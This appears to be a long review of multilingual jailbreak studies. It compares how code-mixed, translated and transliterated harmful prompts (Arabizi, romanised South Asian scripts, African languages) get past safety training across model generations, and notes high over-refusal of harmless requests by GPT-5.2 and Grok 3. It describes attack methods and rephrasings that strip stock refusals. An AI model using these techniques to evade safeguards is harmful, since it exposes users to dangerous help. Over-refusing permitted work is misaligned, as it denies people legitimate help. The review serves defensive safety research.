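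If GPT-3.5 had refused every prompt it deflected, the jailbreak success rate would have stayed at 26.5%. If it had complied with all of them, the rate would have been 73.8%. The same calculation gives a range of 24.2% to 37.2% for GPT-4o and 10.4% to 17.4% for GPT-5.2. These last two ranges don't overlap, so the success rate fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 whatever one assumes about deflections. GPT-3.5's range overlaps with GPT-4o's, and the size of the earlier decline depends on whether GPT-3.5 would have treated the prompts it missed much like the ones it understood.

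The decline from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 also appears in every language. The success rate fell least in Igbo, by 45% (from 23.3% to 12.8%), and most in Yoruba, by 67%. With 343 prompts per model, even the Igbo decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

The judge also counted evasive answers as deflections, so some deflections don't reflect a failure to understand. GPT-5.2 deflected 7.6% of the same requests in plain English, slightly more than the 7.0% it deflected in mixed form, so on average mixing languages no longer seems to confuse it. Amharic is the exception, at 15.2%. Models break its script, Ge'ez, into many more tokens than Latin letters, and Akinode and colleagues suspect that this makes Amharic harder to understand.

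Deflection can distort results for other models as badly as it does for GPT-3.5. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, using a judge with a separate label for confused answers. The judge gave that label to about 30% of the model's answers to harmful code-mixed prompts. A test with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would have scored the model as 96% safe.

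### Little difference from English

Mixing languages added almost nothing to the success rate on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In English, the same 343 requests drew harmful answers from GPT-4o 23.6% of the time and from GPT-5.2 9.3% of the time. The code-switching ratios are:

GPT-4o: 24.2 ÷ 23.6 = 1.03

GPT-5.2: 10.4 ÷ 9.3 = 1.12

Both mixed-language rates lie well within the margin of error of the English rates (19% to 28% for GPT-4o and 6% to 13% for GPT-5.2). Yoo and colleagues found a far higher ratio, 1.91, for nominally the same GPT-4o in 2024. The difference must therefore come mostly from the tests, so the fall from 1.91 to 1.12 is not evidence of progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

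The ratio depended heavily on the choice of requests. TukaBench also contains the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, in faithful translations and in versions that two native speakers adapted to African settings. It has no mixed-language versions of these requests, but the results for prompts entirely in African languages show how much the English baseline varies. The averages in the table cover the same six languages as before.

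| Requests | Language | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 343 locally written | English | 23.6 | 9.3 | 61 |
| 343 locally written | Mixed with English | 24.2 | 10.4 | 57 |
| 343 locally written | African languages only | 25.9 | 12.9 | 50 |
| JailbreakBench | English | 3.0 | 1.0 | 67 |
| JailbreakBench | African languages only | 15.7 | 3.2 | 80 |
| JailbreakBench, adapted | English | 23.0 | 7.0 | 70 |
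| JailbreakBench, adapted | African languages only | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59 |

On the original JailbreakBench requests, translation raised GPT-4o's compliance rate about fivefold, from 3.0% to 15.7%. On the locally written requests, it raised the rate by only a tenth, because GPT-4o already failed much more often on them in English, not because it handled African languages better. The adapted requests also made it fail more often in English, so unfamiliar names, institutions and settings seem to weaken safety training even when the whole prompt is in English. A code-switching ratio close to 1 can therefore mean that a model is equally safe or equally unsafe in both forms. GPT-4o is closer to equally unsafe, since it complied with nearly a quarter of these requests either way.

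Mixed prompts were also slightly less effective than prompts entirely in an African language. Among engaged answers, GPT-4o's success rate was 33% on fully translated requests and 28% on mixed ones, while GPT-5.2's was 15% and 11%. The English words in a mixed prompt helped the models understand it, which led to refusal at least as much as to compliance.

The way the collectors chose the requests probably makes GPT-5.2's improvement look smaller than it was. They removed requests that GPT-5.2 easily recognized but did not do the same for GPT-4o, so the set lacks requests that GPT-4o would have answered and GPT-5.2 would have refused. The table fits this explanation, because in both English and African languages the rate fell further on the two versions of JailbreakBench, which nobody had screened against GPT-5.2, than on the locally written requests. But JailbreakBench has been public since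 2024, so part of the 80% fall may be due to GPT-5.2 having been trained on its prompts. The screening was not severe, since GPT-5.2 still refused 83.1% of the finished requests in English.

The screening also puts GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage against models from other developers, because a request that got past GPT-5.2 is not necessarily hard for Claude or Gemini to recognise as harmful.

### What native speakers found

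The labels given by GPT-4.1, the judge, often differed from those given by people. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages label five models' answers to the same 50 prompts, for 1,500 answers in all. GPT-4.1's label matched the majority label about 65% of the time on average, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. These prompts were entirely in African languages, so GPT-4.1 may have been more reliable on mixed prompts if the models answered more of those in English.

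The disagreement affects the estimated level of risk more than the trend. Native speakers rated 47.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 25.7% of GPT-5.2's as harmful. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the figures for the 343 locally written requests in the same languages were 25.9% and 12.9%. If the 50 prompts are typical, GPT-4.1 detected only about half of the harmful answers that people would have found, and the true rates on mixed prompts could be well above 24% and 10%. The relative fall is similar, at 45% for the native speakers and 50% for GPT-4.1. Excluding deflections, the native speakers' figures fall from 68% to 33%.

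GPT-4.1's labels matched those of native speakers more often for GPT-5.2's answers (72%) than for GPT-4o's (60%). But GPT-4.1's errors could explain the result on mixed prompts only if it had caught every harmful answer from GPT-4o and just 43% of those from GPT-5.2. Nothing in the native speakers' labels suggests such a large difference.

Amharic is again the weak spot, where the native speakers saw hardly any improvement. They judged 32% of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 28% of GPT-5.2's, a difference of two answers out of 50. They also disagreed most often in Amharic, where all three annotators chose different labels for 36 of 250 answers, compared with 49 of 1,250 in the other five languages together.

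### More refusals of harmless requests

GPT-5.2 seems to have lowered its attack success rate partly by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests that resemble its harmful ones in topic and wording. In English, GPT-4o refused 45% of these harmless requests and GPT-5.2 refused 72%.

The pattern was similar in the six African languages. Refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests rose from 76% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.2, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 41% to 59%. The gap between them stayed at about 35 percentage points, though it had little room to widen with harmful requests already refused so often. Still, these figures suggest that greater caution explains a good part of the improvement, and they give no clear evidence that GPT-5.2 is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in these languages.

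The refusal rates for harmless requests are surprisingly high, and the judge may have inflated them. Its instructions describe each request as harmful, which could lead it to mistake a cautious but helpful answer for a refusal. Akinode and colleagues accept the rates and suggest that the models react to alarming words without considering the whole sentence, though such refusals would still stop an attacker. They did not test harmless requests in mixed languages, so the effect on ordinary bilingual users is unknown.

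### Exceptions and models from other developers

Not every developer's models show the decline seen in the GPT line. The table lists the other models the team tested on mixed prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Deflections (%) | Success among engaged answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.3 | 36.9 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 9.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 21.7 | 15.1 | 25.6 |
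| Gemma 4 (31B) | 18.1 | 7.7 | 19.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.5 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 19.2 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 10.0 | 13.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 4.8 | 40.9 | 8.1 |

The jailbreak success rate nearly doubled from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the newer model appears much less safe. Much of the increase could come from the newer model engaging with more prompts, as deflections dropped from 36.9% to 9.0%. Among answers that engaged with the prompt, the success rate rose by less, from 22.7% to 29.5%.

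But both Gemini models' deflection rates look wrong. Adding English to an African-language prompt reduced the average deflection rate of almost every model, as expected. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the rate from 13% to 37%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cut the rate from 60% to 9%, while the share of harmful answers rose from 2.7% to 26.8%. No other model's share of harmful answers changed nearly as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did far better than its predecessor on prompts entirely in African languages. It deflected 21.9% of the harmful English requests in TukaBench, more than any other model, and poor English comprehension is very unlikely to be the reason.

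Technical settings might explain some of this. The team limited the output of several reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 2,000 tokens, which they intended to leave enough room for an answer. But these models write out intermediate steps first, and one that reached the limit while reasoning would return a truncated answer or none. Under the judge's instructions, incomplete answers count as deflections.

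Posts on Google's developer forum describe faults of this kind. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 models returned empty text under a limit of 100 tokens, which is far stricter than TukaBench's limit. In *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, another user suspects that Gemini 3 Pro reasoned for so long that it produced no answer. That user had set the model to always choose the most likely token, as in TukaBench. These are individual complaints about other tasks, so they don't establish what went wrong here. Without the raw answers, the Gemini figures are too erratic to show a trend in either direction. The same problem is unlikely to have affected GPT-5.2 much, since it deflected so few prompts.

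The apparent improvement in Google's open Gemma models, from 21.7% harmful answers for Gemma 3 to 18.1% for Gemma 4, depends on one strange result. Gemma 4 gave no harmful answers to the 343 prompts mixing Swahili and English. Its rate was between 18.7% and 25.7% in the other five languages, and 19.5% when the same requests were entirely in Swahili. An error in the data seems more likely than perfect safety in one language. Without Swahili, the averages are nearly the same, at 22.1% for Gemma 3 and 21.8% for Gemma 4. Among engaged answers, the rate fell slightly, from 26% to 24%.

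The Grok models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, cannot be compared on mixed prompts because xAI withdrew Grok 3 and Grok 4 during the tests. On the same requests written entirely in African languages, the success rate fell from 28.8% for Grok 3 to 17.2% for Grok 4.3. In Amharic it rose from 13.1% to 18.4%, but deflections fell from 50.1% to 27.4%. Among answers that were not deflections, the success rate was almost unchanged, at 26% and 25%, so the overall rate rose because Grok 4.3 was better at Amharic, not because it was less safe.

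Mixed prompts succeeded about half as often against Claude Opus 4.8 as against Claude Haiku 4.5, at 11.3% and 21.8%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generation, because Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap tier and Opus its large one. The averages for both Claude models also include isiXhosa, unlike the others in the table. When the same requests were in English, the rates were much closer, at 19.8% for Opus and 22.7% for Haiku. Opus gave harmful answers less often when the request was partly in an African language than when it was in English.

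The JailbreakBench results show more clearly that the two Claude models differ mainly in languages other than English. Both gave harmful answers to 2% of the English requests. When the requests were in Yoruba, Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 58%, Opus to 7%, and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-tier model, to 8%. Haiku 4.5 was a recent model with strong safety training in English, yet it was about as vulnerable to plain translation into Yoruba as GPT-4 had been to Zulu in 2023. An average for a developer's latest flagship is a poor guide to the cheaper models that many applications use.

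GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, came close to GPT-5.2, with 10.0% harmful answers overall and 11.6% among engaged answers. Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest success rate of all, 4.8%, but it deflected 41% of the prompts. Like Gemini, it deflected far more often once English was added, which is odd and may also reflect truncated answers. In Swahili, however, it deflected only 6.7% of prompts, gave harmful answers to 5.2% and refused the rest, so confusion alone does not explain its low score. Among engaged answers, its average rises to 8.1%, still below GPT-5.2's. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, fell in the middle of the group at 18.8%, slightly below its 23.3% in English. TukaBench includes no earlier Llama or Qwen model, so its results don't establish whether either line has improved.

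## Llama and Qwen models

Old versions of open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen stay available after newer ones are released, so a researcher could still test every generation on the same prompts. No published study appears to have done this with harmful mixed-language prompts. Such a study would be feasible, since *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2 and Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5, though it examined false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request.

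### The nearest comparisons across generations

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, came closest to comparing generations of Llama. They gave the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages to Llama 3.1 (405B), Llama 3.3 (70B) and Llama 4 Maverick. In the main test, each model had to state in a fixed format whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and an attack succeeded if the model complied. The success rate was 92.2% for Llama 3.1 and 97.8% for both Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

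The attacks wrap pressuring instructions, such as a demand to ignore earlier rules, around harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, so these rates do not measure how often the models gave harmful answers. Llama 3.3 complied with nearly all of the attacks but refused 92% of harmless tasks without those instructions. The fixed format seems to have affected the results more than any recognition of harm did.

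A smaller part of the benchmark tests safety more directly, with 60 harmful requests, five per language, which the models answered in free text. The three Llama models failed to refuse 19%, 21% and 20% of them. These rates show no decline, but the sample is small, the models differ greatly in size, and the requests were not designed to mix languages.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also rewrote prompts from the main test in Latin letters. Compliance fell by 53 percentage points on Llama 3.1, 43 on Llama 3.3 and 33 on Llama 4. Because the tasks are harmless, the smaller drops probably mean that the newer models handle transliterated text better, and the results are not evidence about safety training.

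The closest studies of Qwen provide weaker evidence. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5, 3 and 3.5 models instructions that mixed English with Indian languages, but they measured accuracy on ordinary tasks. Their only safety task was labelling text as toxic, and the toxic text itself was not mixed. They also report identical results in every column for Qwen 2.5 (7B), Qwen 3.5 (9B) and Mistral (7B), which is almost certainly an error. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen 2.5 and 3, but on fully translated prompts.

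Both Yoo and colleagues' 2024 test and Akinode and colleagues' TukaBench included GPT-4o, so it can serve as a rough baseline. Among engaged answers, mixed prompts succeeded 1.1 times as often on Llama 3 (8B) as on GPT-4o in the 2024 test, and 0.8 times as often on Llama 4 Maverick in TukaBench. For Qwen, the ratio was 1.4 with Qwen 1.5 (7B) and 0.3 with Qwen 3.5 (27B). This hints at progress, especially for Qwen. But the later models are also much larger, and Yoo and colleagues found that, within a single generation, larger models gave fewer harmful answers. The two tests also used different languages, which may suit one developer's models better than another's.

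### Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 in 18 languages

The most detailed results for these families come from single generations. *Minionese* tested Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Aya Expanse (8B), a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere. The team took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and used GPT-5.4 to write a harmless twin for each, with the same structure but benign phrases in place of the harmful ones. They then produced four versions of every prompt in 18 languages, 55,440 prompts in all:

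- Standard translation puts the whole prompt into the other language.
- Code-switching translates only the words that differ between the harmful prompt and its twin, and leaves the rest in English.
- Transliteration translates the whole prompt and then changes its script, to Latin letters for most languages and to Cyrillic for Romance languages such as French.
- "Translationese" translates the prompt, translates it back and translates it again, which gives it the wording typical of machine translation.

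The team grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists for them. The table gives the main results for code-switching and transliteration.

| Tier | Languages | Code-switching success | Transliteration success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most text) | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | Moderate to high | Chinese 97% (Llama); French 0% (Qwen, Aya) |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | Moderate to high | Korean 99% (Llama), 98% (Aya); Arabic 84% (Aya) |
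| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | Moderate to high | Hindi 99% (Llama) |
| 4 (least text) | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese | Llama: Yoruba 82%, Zulu 85%, Guaraní 46%; Aya: 62%, 62%, 42% | Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic 0% (Qwen, Aya) |

Success rates varied less between tiers for code-switching than for standard translation. On Llama, standard translation's success rate rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to almost 80% in Tier 4. Its Tier 4 averages were lower on Qwen (about 55%) and Aya (about 35%).

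According to the team, code-switching was the most effective of the four prompt types in Tier 4. That was true for Aya but not for Llama, on which fully translated prompts succeeded 100% of the time in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu. Keeping part of the prompt in English made Llama somewhat more likely to refuse in those two languages, much as it did for the GPT models in TukaBench.

Refusals dropped most sharply between Tiers 2 and 3. The share of language and prompt-type combinations in which the model mostly refused fell from 75% to 31% for both Llama and Aya, and from 88% to 50% for Qwen. Each of these tiers has only 16 combinations, so Llama's drop is from 12 to 5.

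Transliteration into Latin letters was most effective for languages that normally use another script, such as Korean and Hindi. The very low success rates for Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic are less trustworthy. Both languages already use Latin letters, so transliteration should change little. Yet success on Qwen fell from 75% with standard translation to 0% with transliteration in Yoruba, and from 90% to 0% in Scottish Gaelic.

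The Qwen figures also contradict one another. The team reports Yoruba's 0% success rate as 38 points below the English baseline, which implies a baseline of 38%. They report Russian as 48 points below the same baseline, which would make its success rate −10%.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

All of these rates depend on a generous definition of success. The team translated non-English answers into English and ran them through WildGuard, an open classifier that can detect both refusals and harmful content. They used only its refusal label and counted every other answer as a successful attack, even if it was confused.

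The team first removed incoherent answers. Their filter rejected an answer if it was shorter than 20 characters, contained too many invalid characters, or was in neither English nor the language of the prompt. Almost every answer passed. But the filter only checks readability, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would pass. The team also compared some of WildGuard's labels with human labels and found complete agreement. This supports the refusal labels but doesn't show that the remaining answers were harmful.

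The success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. In TukaBench, the *Minionese* rule would raise the rate on Qwen 3.5 from 4.8% to 45.7%, because the model deflected so many of the mixed prompts.

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by reporting refusals and harmful answers separately. In their check of 185 answers, two judge models agreed with people more closely on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it was unsafe. Refusal is therefore sensible to measure, as long as answers that aren't refusals are not assumed to be harmful.

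Models are especially likely to misunderstand transliterated text. The romanised Chinese in *Minionese* has no tone marks, so many unrelated words look the same. A rate of 97% on Llama may mean that the model understood almost all of these prompts and complied, or that it did not understand many of them.

Swahili is harder to explain. It belongs to Tier 3, but standard translation succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen 2.5 and 95% on Aya. Qin and colleagues found almost the same rate, 94.9%, for Qwen 3 (8B) on translated MultiJail prompts. In seven other languages, from Italian to Javanese, its rates were between 9.5% and 22.2%. Qwen 3 appears no safer in Swahili than Qwen 2.5, but a rate near 95% is suspiciously high because MultiJail includes questions with perfectly acceptable answers. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, may have labelled confused ones as unsafe.

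### How a model can detect harm and still not refuse

*Minionese* also examines the models' activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes a prompt. It records them at the last token before the answer begins, for harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the activations. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In Tiers 1 to 3, the probe scored at least 0.85 on all three models. The activations therefore contained information about harm even in languages where the models often failed to refuse.

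The next step was to find the refusal direction, a direction in the activations associated with refusing. The team calculated it from English prompts:

refusal direction = (average activations when the model refused − average activations when it complied) ÷ the length of that difference

The refusal signal for a new prompt is the part of its activations that points in this direction. According to the team, the model refuses if the signal exceeds a threshold.

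A model could detect harm and still comply. Suppose it refuses when the signal along its refusal direction exceeds 5, and a harmful phrase shifts its activations by 10 units. If the shift is at 40° to the refusal direction, it adds 10 × cos 40° = 7.7 to the signal, and the model refuses. If the same phrase in another language causes an equally large shift at 80°, it adds only 1.7, and the model complies, even though a probe trained on that language can still find the shift.

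The team's measurements are consistent with this. They compared the pattern that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English with its counterpart in each other language. The two patterns were 40° to 65° apart for Tier 1 languages and 85° to 90° apart for Tier 4, where 90° means they have nothing in common. Along the main refusal direction, Llama's separation between harmful and harmless prompts averaged 0.75 in the other languages, 27% of its 2.8 in English. Qwen kept 55% of its English separation and Aya 62%. Jailbreaks that used standard translation into Tier 4 languages worked best on Llama, which kept the least separation, and worst on Aya, which kept the most.

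In Tier 4, the failure often seems to come earlier. The probe's score for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to 0.5 in the later layers of all three models, so harmful and harmless prompts had become almost indistinguishable. In these two languages, success rates against Llama under standard translation were 100% and 97%. But a model that cannot tell a harmful request from its harmless counterpart has probably not understood it well enough to give much dangerous help, so many of those "successes" may have given attackers little of use.

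*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives a similar explanation based on models' answers: the model understood the intent but did not connect it to refusal. But it also describes repetition, made-up content and a weak grasp of meaning in answers from Llama and Mistral in Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. Those are symptoms of poor comprehension, so both problems probably occur together.

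The *Minionese* account calls for caution for two further reasons. First, a probe can succeed by picking up the words that differ between the twins, whether or not that information affects the model's response. Second, a key relationship differs across the three models. Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal on Llama and Aya (correlations of −0.68 and −0.79), but a stronger one on Qwen (+0.53).

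The team did all of this analysis of the models' internals on fully translated prompts. They suggest that code-switching succeeds differently, by disrupting how a model identifies the language it is reading. They have not tested this, and their proposed next step is to run experiments that alter the activations directly.

### How mixing changes the influence of harmful words

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* tested Llama 3.1 (8B), Mistral (7B) and Microsoft's Phi (4B) on prompts that mixed English with one of ten other languages. The other language supplied the grammar and about 60% of each prompt. One set of prompts covered widely recognised harms such as extremism, and a smaller set of 300 covered local sensitivities such as caste. GPT-4o labelled each answer as harmful or not.

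| Model | General, English (%) | General, mixed (%) | Local, English (%) | Local, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 27.8 | 49.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.2 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 84.7 |
| Phi (4B) | 9.2 | 67.6 | 36.6 | 68.7 |

On the general prompts, attacks on Llama had the highest success rate in English and the lowest when the prompts mixed languages. Its code-switching ratio was 1.8, compared with 4.0 for Mistral and 7.4 for Phi. The effect on Llama varied widely by language, with the success rate rising from 21.6% to 27.3% when prompts mixed Spanish with English, and from 27.0% to 74.3% when they mixed Russian with English. On the local prompts, attacks on Llama and Mistral already succeeded about three-quarters of the time in English, which left little room for mixing to raise the rate.

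The size of the increase is uncertain. Native speakers disagreed with GPT-4o's labels on 16.7% of the Hindi answers they checked and 20% of the Bengali ones. The general English rates for individual languages are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests 74 prompts per language. The mixed rates are not, so they cannot come from the same number of answers.

To explain the increase, the team ranked the words of each prompt by their influence on the answer, using the attribution scores described earlier. They gave each word a score of 1 divided by its rank and compared the two versions:

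loss of influence = (1 ÷ rank in English) − (1 ÷ rank in the mixed prompt)

A word that drops from first to fourth place loses 0.75 (1 − 0.25), while one that drops from tenth to twentieth loses only 0.05. When the English answer was safe and the mixed-language one harmful, words such as "parasites" and "disgusting" lost much of their influence. When both answers were safe, influence changed little. The team concludes that mixing languages hides the words that would otherwise prompt a refusal.

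That conclusion is plausible but incomplete. When both answers were harmful, the harmful words kept their influence but the model complied, so their influence alone does not produce a refusal. These results are also presented as word clouds, which show examples of the pattern but don't measure how consistent it is.

A further experiment complicates the explanation that mixing works by hiding harmful words. If it did, translating only those words should work about as well. The team tested this by translating the most toxic words in English questions and asking for a mixed-language answer. On Mistral, natural mixing with Bengali had succeeded 64% of the time. Translating only the most toxic word succeeded 28% of the time, and translating the two most toxic words succeeded 18% of the time, about the same as plain English. The Spanish figures were 76%, 51% and 39%. Translating fairly neutral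 words succeeded about 64% of the time on average across the ten languages, much closer to the 72% for natural mixing. Translating the words around a harmful term therefore seems to matter more than translating the term itself.

*Minionese* translates only the harmful words in its code-switched prompts, so its results may not carry over to the way bilingual people write. Zhou and colleagues compared translating the harmful content with translating the instruction that introduces it, in both Chinese and Spanish. In three of four comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, translating the harmful content led to about five percentage points fewer refusals, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap was 13.7 points for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish and under 2 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

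This seems to conflict with the finding that translating toxic words yields fewer harmful answers than translating neutral ones. Both could be true if a model that fails to recognize the harmful words neither refuses nor gives useful help. *Minionese* would count such answers as successful attacks.

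## Prompts written in another alphabet

Published results on transliterated prompts conflict. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) found that Arabic requests in Latin letters drew more harmful answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet than the same requests in Arabic script. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that prompts in 12 South Asian languages succeeded far less often in Latin letters. Part of the conflict probably comes from how each team counted answers in which the model had misunderstood the prompt.

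No published study appears to have given the same harmful transliterated prompts to successive GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The closest is a 2026 retest on open models, which includes one usable pair of Qwen generations.

### Arabic in Latin letters

Arabic has two common Latin spellings. Scholars and language learners use a transliteration with accented letters. Young people texting each other use chat spelling, also called Arabizi, in which digits stand for some sounds that Latin letters lack. The word for "morning", صباح, is "ṣbāḥ" in transliteration and "9ba7" in Arabizi.

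Al Ghanim and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench prompts into Arabic with GPT-3.5, proofread the translations and converted them letter by letter into both kinds of spelling. They also made a version of the chat spelling without digits. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and read the answers themselves because they expected automatic labels to mislead. One model had answered a question about making a bomb with instructions about an Egyptian desert called "the bomb".

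The study counted misunderstandings separately, along with answers that only translated the prompt or converted it back into Arabic script. Both kinds appear as deflections in the table.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4: harmful (%) | GPT-4: deflected (%) | GPT-4: success among engaged answers (%) | Claude 3 Sonnet: harmful (%) | Claude 3 Sonnet: deflected (%) | Claude 3 Sonnet: success among engaged answers (%) |
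|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Standard Arabic | 2.50 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Scholarly transliteration | 12.12 | 52.1 | 25.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Chat spelling with digits | 3.46 | 79.4 | 16.8 | 1.92 | 53.5 | 4.1 |
| Chat spelling without digits | 10.19 | 57.5 | 24.0 | 4.62 | 34.6 | 7.1 |

Prompts in standard Arabic were a weak attack on both models. Adding a known jailbreak instruction raised the success rate on GPT-4 only to 6.35%, about half the rate for scholarly transliteration without the instruction.

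A rate of 12% was not high for 2023, though. The same version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of these prompts in Yong and colleagues' Zulu translation. Transliterated Arabic scored lower partly because GPT-4 deflected more than half of those prompts. When GPT-4 engaged with a transliterated request, it complied about a quarter of the time, roughly ten times as often as in standard Arabic. The raw rate for chat spelling with digits was only 3.46%, but GPT-4 failed to engage with four-fifths of those prompts.

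Claude 3 Sonnet refused about 90% of the prompts in scholarly transliteration, but not always because it had recognised the harm. At least 14% of its refusals cited copyright, which was irrelevant to the prompts. A harmless request for a blog post about friendship and love, in the same spelling, also got a reply about copyright. Some of the copyright refusals also warned about the harmful topic, so Claude had understood at least those prompts.

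GPT-4 had a similar quirk in standard Arabic. It refused some requests for false information by incorrectly identifying itself as a Google assistant. Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest that both models learned to associate particular words with stock replies, so changing those words could remove the refusal.

To test this, they made small changes to the prompts that had triggered the odd replies and to other prompts that the models had refused. On Claude, harmful answers rose from 1.67% to 14.17% for the copyright group and from zero to 5.06% for the rest. On GPT-4, they rose from zero to 18.75% for the "Google" group and from zero to 0.88% for the rest. Refusals in the copyright and "Google" groups seem more fragile than the others. But the "Google" group had only 24 prompts, and its requests may also have differed from the rest in topic. The GPT-4 half of the test used Arabic script, so it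 can't explain why changing the alphabet weakened GPT-4's refusals.

A further experiment supports a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 could already refuse these requests once it had put them into a familiar form. When a system prompt told it to convert and translate the transliterated text before answering, harmful answers fell from 12.12% to 0.77%. Refusals rose from 36% to 83%, and misunderstandings fell by almost half.

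### Lower success in South Asian languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested 12 models on their benchmark of 45,216 prompts. To compare scripts, they used software to produce each prompt in its native script, in Latin letters, and with lines alternating between the two. When models had to state their decision in a fixed format, the average success rate was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in the alternating version.

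The rate fell in all 12 languages, most in Urdu (from 80.0% to 36.9%) and least in Tamil (from 67.9% to 44.8%). The drop varied far more between models. The table covers the nine non-Llama models.

| Model | Overall success (%) | Change in Latin letters (points) | Change with alternating lines (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | −9.2 | −16.1 |
| Grok 3 | 62.0 | −44.1 | −30.2 |
| Grok 4 | 68.9 | −21.9 | −20.5 |
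| Command R | 78.8 | −42.1 | −29.2 |
| Command A | 86.7 | −59.1 | −49.9 |
| Ministral (8B) | 58.0 | −35.3 | −15.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 74.5 | −63.6 | −48.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 90.4 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Sarvam 1 | 95.9 | −0.1 | +2.7 |

The script hardly changed the success rate of jailbreaks against Sarvam 1, an Indian model built for South Asian languages, but that rate was already close to the maximum.

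In the main test, "success" means agreeing to a harmless task, so these figures contradict the Arabic results less directly than they seem to. The paper opens with a harmful example, a request about making a bomb that several models answered when it was written in Odia script and often refused when it was written in Latin letters, but the averages do not come from requests like that.

The two studies also score confused answers differently. Under the benchmark's rules, an abstention or a malformed answer counts as non-compliance, so prompts a model cannot read will tend to lower the success rate. In *Minionese*, where Hindi and Korean in Latin letters scored up to 99%, a confused answer counted as a success. The same misreading could therefore lower one study's success rate and raise the other's. Abstention rates for each script would show whether this affected the benchmark, but Pattnayak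 and Chowdhuri don't report them. Their totals are also hard to interpret. For example, Llama 3.1's success rate of 92.2% and abstention rate of 39.6% cannot both be shares of the same set of answers.

They attribute the drop to the way models split text into tokens. Their evidence is that the change in success has a correlation of about 0.3 with the share of Latin letters and about −0.3 with the number of bytes per character. Each correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation (0.3² = 0.09). The two measures also largely overlap, because in the usual encoding a Latin letter takes one byte and a character in most South Asian scripts takes three. The sign of the first correlation is puzzling too, because taken literally it means that success fell less as the share of Latin letters grew, which is the reverse of the main result.

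The benchmark's other track lets models answer freely, and the attacks succeeded between 93.4% and 100% of the time on every model. These results can't be used to rank generations because the tasks are harmless, so a perfectly safe and helpful model and a model with no safety training would both score 100%.

On the fixed-format track, the overall attack success rate rose from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but this seems to reflect mostly a drop in needless refusals rather than a decline in safety. Grok 3 refused 57.0% of harmless tasks that came with no attack, while Grok 4 refused 3.6%.

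### What unfamiliar spellings do to a model

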